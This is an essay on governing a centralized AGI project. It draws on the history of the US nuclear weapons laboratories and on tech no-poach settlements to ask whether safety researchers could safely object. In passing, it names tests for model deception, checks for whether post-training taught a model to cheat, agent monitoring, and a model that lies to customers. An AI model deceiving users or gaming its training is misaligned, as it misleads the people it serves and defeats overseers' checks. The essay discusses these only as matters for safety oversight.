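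An AGI project could copy much of the review system used by the American nuclear weapons laboratories by giving a second laboratory the same model and asking it to run its own tests for deception. But the directors of the weapons laboratories choose the questions and receive the answers, so the system helps an honest manager more than it restrains a reckless one. To restrain a reckless manager, a second AI laboratory would have to choose some of its own questions and report to someone above both directors. It would also have to survive budget cuts. In 1996 and 1997, separate teams re-examined the entire W76 warhead from scratch, but the weapons laboratories later replaced that process with smaller reviews they found less cumbersome.

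### Could a scientist change laboratories?

In the 1980s Roy Woodruff directed weapons development at Livermore, which was working on an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy Soviet missiles. Woodruff thought that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were giving officials in Washington a far too optimistic account of it. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send corrections. Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985, and he alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to an analyst and ordered that he get no assignments that would make him visible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

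Los Alamos had no stake in defending the laser. Its physicists reviewed a 1985 test and found that oxygen in the targets had glowed and produced false readings, a problem the Livermore physicist George Maenchen had already raised. The National Academies committee credits Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible. Maenchen's warning carried more weight once a competitor with the same expertise confirmed it.

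Congress's auditors at the GAO gave a more mixed account of the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). They confirmed that Batzel had held back the letters, but found that Woodruff had briefed one of the intended recipients in person for about two hours. Woodruff and his colleagues had also made hopeful statements similar to many of Teller's, and Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's were accurate.

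Woodruff was visiting Los Alamos when newspapers broke the story in 1987, and the scientists there gave him a standing ovation. He took a job there in 1990. So a critic could move to the other laboratory and stay in his field, but it took Woodruff more than four years, and by then a new director at Livermore had given him better work.

Such moves are now common. The National Academies committee reports a concern that the two laboratories may become too alike to give each other independent opinions, because so many staff and managers move between them and they share programs and methods. Being able to move gives a scientist more protection from her employer, but if too many people move, the second laboratory's opinion may be less useful.

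### One project that only pre-trains

A second AGI laboratory would be expensive and could restart the race that centralizing was supposed to end. Another proposal keeps a single project but restricts it to a few tasks. The project would do pre-training, in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data, and test models for catastrophic dangers. It could do post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour, only as far as those tasks required, including to make AI agents that help with its research.

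More than five companies would do the remaining work of adapting the models to particular uses, building products around them, selling access, and assessing the safety of each use. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. It would have no Western competitor in pre-training because nobody else could increase the effective compute used for it.

Even supporters of the idea are unsure whether anyone could hold such a powerful organization to so short a list of tasks. Forethought points out that a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can undo real competition. The boundary between the two stages is another difficulty. Models now gain many new abilities in post-training, so if the law limited only pre-training, companies could race at the later stage. If it limited both, the companies would have less work for safety researchers.

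### Which skills would have several buyers

The table gives a judgement about how the market for safety skills would look under this plan.

| Skill | Who would hire for it |
|---|---|
| Testing whether people can misuse a product | Every company selling access |
| Monitoring AI agents at work | The companies and the project |
| Finding out whether post-training taught a model to cheat | The companies and the project |
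| Working out what a model computes internally | The project, and any company allowed to hold the weights |
| Testing a new model for dangerous abilities before its release to companies | The project and any evaluators it admits |
| Overseeing the agents that do the project's own research | The project |
| Judging whether the next pre-training run is safe | The project |

Someone who tests products for misuse would have about as many possible employers as now. A researcher who judges pre-training runs would still have only one employer for that speciality, but the companies would value her related skills. Suppose, in the invented example, that a job at one of them is worth 60 to her, compared with 30 for leaving frontier safety work. After renegotiation, her job at the project is worth 85 and her threshold for objecting falls from 12 to 7.5. If the project keeps her pay at 100, the threshold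 falls from 21 to 12. This is an improvement, though rival developers would have brought the threshold down to 3.

Because the companies would also depend on the project for their models, one that hired the project's best-known critic might worry about getting the next model late. The law would therefore have to require the project to supply every company on the same terms. Even then, companies that profit from better models would have little sympathy for a researcher who wanted to delay one. They would listen more readily to complaints about a model that lies to customers, and their engineers could tell whether the complaint was right.

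### Would the employers race each other?

Competition between the weapons laboratories produced smaller and lighter warheads, some of which could fit on submarine-launched missiles. The National Academies committee counts this as a major success. The equivalent for AI would be more capable models sooner, which many safety researchers want to avoid.

Rivalry can also make people defensive. In 1985 Los Alamos suggested that Livermore design a new sensor for its next X-ray laser test. Livermore refused because the change would have delayed the test by about six months. Twenty years later, teams from the two laboratories competed to design a replacement warhead, and each had to criticize the other's design in a large meeting with officials from the military and the agency that funded the laboratories. The criticism improved both designs but left resentment that the National Academies committee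 could still detect in 2015.

The annual cross-checks caused much less trouble. They involve no funding decisions, and former directors told the committee that the checks work because neither laboratory wins or loses. This suggests that a second AI laboratory should check the project's models rather than compete to build better ones.

A laboratory that only checks may gradually lose the ability to check well. The National Academies committee was most worried that Los Alamos and Livermore no longer practised the whole job of designing a weapon, from first idea to engineering prototype. It also warned that within a decade or so nobody at either laboratory would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a weapon. The committee therefore recommended regular contests, perhaps every five years, in which teams would build prototypes that never entered the arsenal. A checking laboratory for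 AI might likewise need to train its own models, smaller than the project's, so that its staff understood how training goes wrong. Researchers who left the project to work there could then keep more of their skills.

### Agreements not to hire

Having several employers helps a researcher only if they compete for her. Around 2007, some well-known Silicon Valley companies had agreed not to. In September 2010, the Justice Department settled with Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to "cold call" one another's employees, meaning recruiters would not approach them uninvited. Each company had a separate agreement with either Apple or Google, and senior executives allegedly sought and enforced these agreements, according to Davis Polk's *Antitrust Division Sues Six Firms for Entering into Illegal Agreements*. Google's hiring manual listed Intel among the companies its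 recruiters could not call, according to eWeek. When Steve Jobs complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, Google fired the recruiter.

An engineer could still apply for jobs herself, but an unexpected call tells her that another company wants her and what it would pay. The Justice Department argued that the agreements probably deprived employees of information and better jobs. AppleInsider's *US Department of Justice orders Apple to end anticompetitive deals* reported that the settlement barred the six companies from any such agreement for five years. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had affected wages. In 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement of a private lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers.

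A safety researcher who already knows every possible employer would lose little if those employers agreed not to recruit her, but far more if they agreed not to hire her. The Justice Department settled with eBay in 2014 over agreements that restrained both recruitment and hiring.

Companies that all built on one project's models would not need a secret meeting to agree not to hire its staff. The project could add a two-year ban on such hiring to its supply contracts and defend it as a precaution against leaks. Every company would sign because it needed the models. A law creating the project would therefore have to forbid these clauses explicitly and let the project protect its secrets by suing people who take them.

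### One funder behind several employers

Two employers with the same funder can act like a single employer without any agreement between them. The University of California managed both the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories for decades, and the Energy Department funded them. In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington backed Teller against Woodruff, saying "I put my money on Dr. Teller", and warned the nation's weapons scientists not to air damaging disagreements in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. When Woodruff later moved to Los Alamos, he had new managers but the same department still funded his work.

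The department could also block a move. In April 2002 the university was half an hour from naming Ray Juzaitis, the head of weapons physics at Los Alamos, as Livermore's director when the energy secretary's office called and put the announcement on hold (*Juzaitis Withdraws as Candidate for LLNL Directorship*, Physics Today, 2002). Juzaitis, who had supervised Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist the government had investigated as a suspected spy, withdrew. Few researchers would attract a cabinet secretary's attention, but an official could stop an ordinary transfer more quietly by delaying a clearance.

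In the invented example, a second laboratory that competed freely for the researcher would make her outside option worth 90 and her job worth 100. Suppose the shared funder would block the rehiring of half of those dismissed for objecting. Her outside option after such a dismissal would have an even chance of being worth 90 or 30, an average of 60. She would stand to lose 40, and her threshold would be 12, the same as with one employer and renegotiated pay. The second laboratory would have raised her salary without making it easier for her to object.

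To avoid this, the law could give each laboratory its own budget from Congress, forbid the funder from vetoing ordinary hires, and have an outside body issue clearances valid at both. Politicians would still decide whether the second laboratory survives. In 1995, with the Cold War over, an advisory panel recommended moving much of Livermore's nuclear weapons work elsewhere, but President Clinton decided that year to keep all three weapons laboratories.
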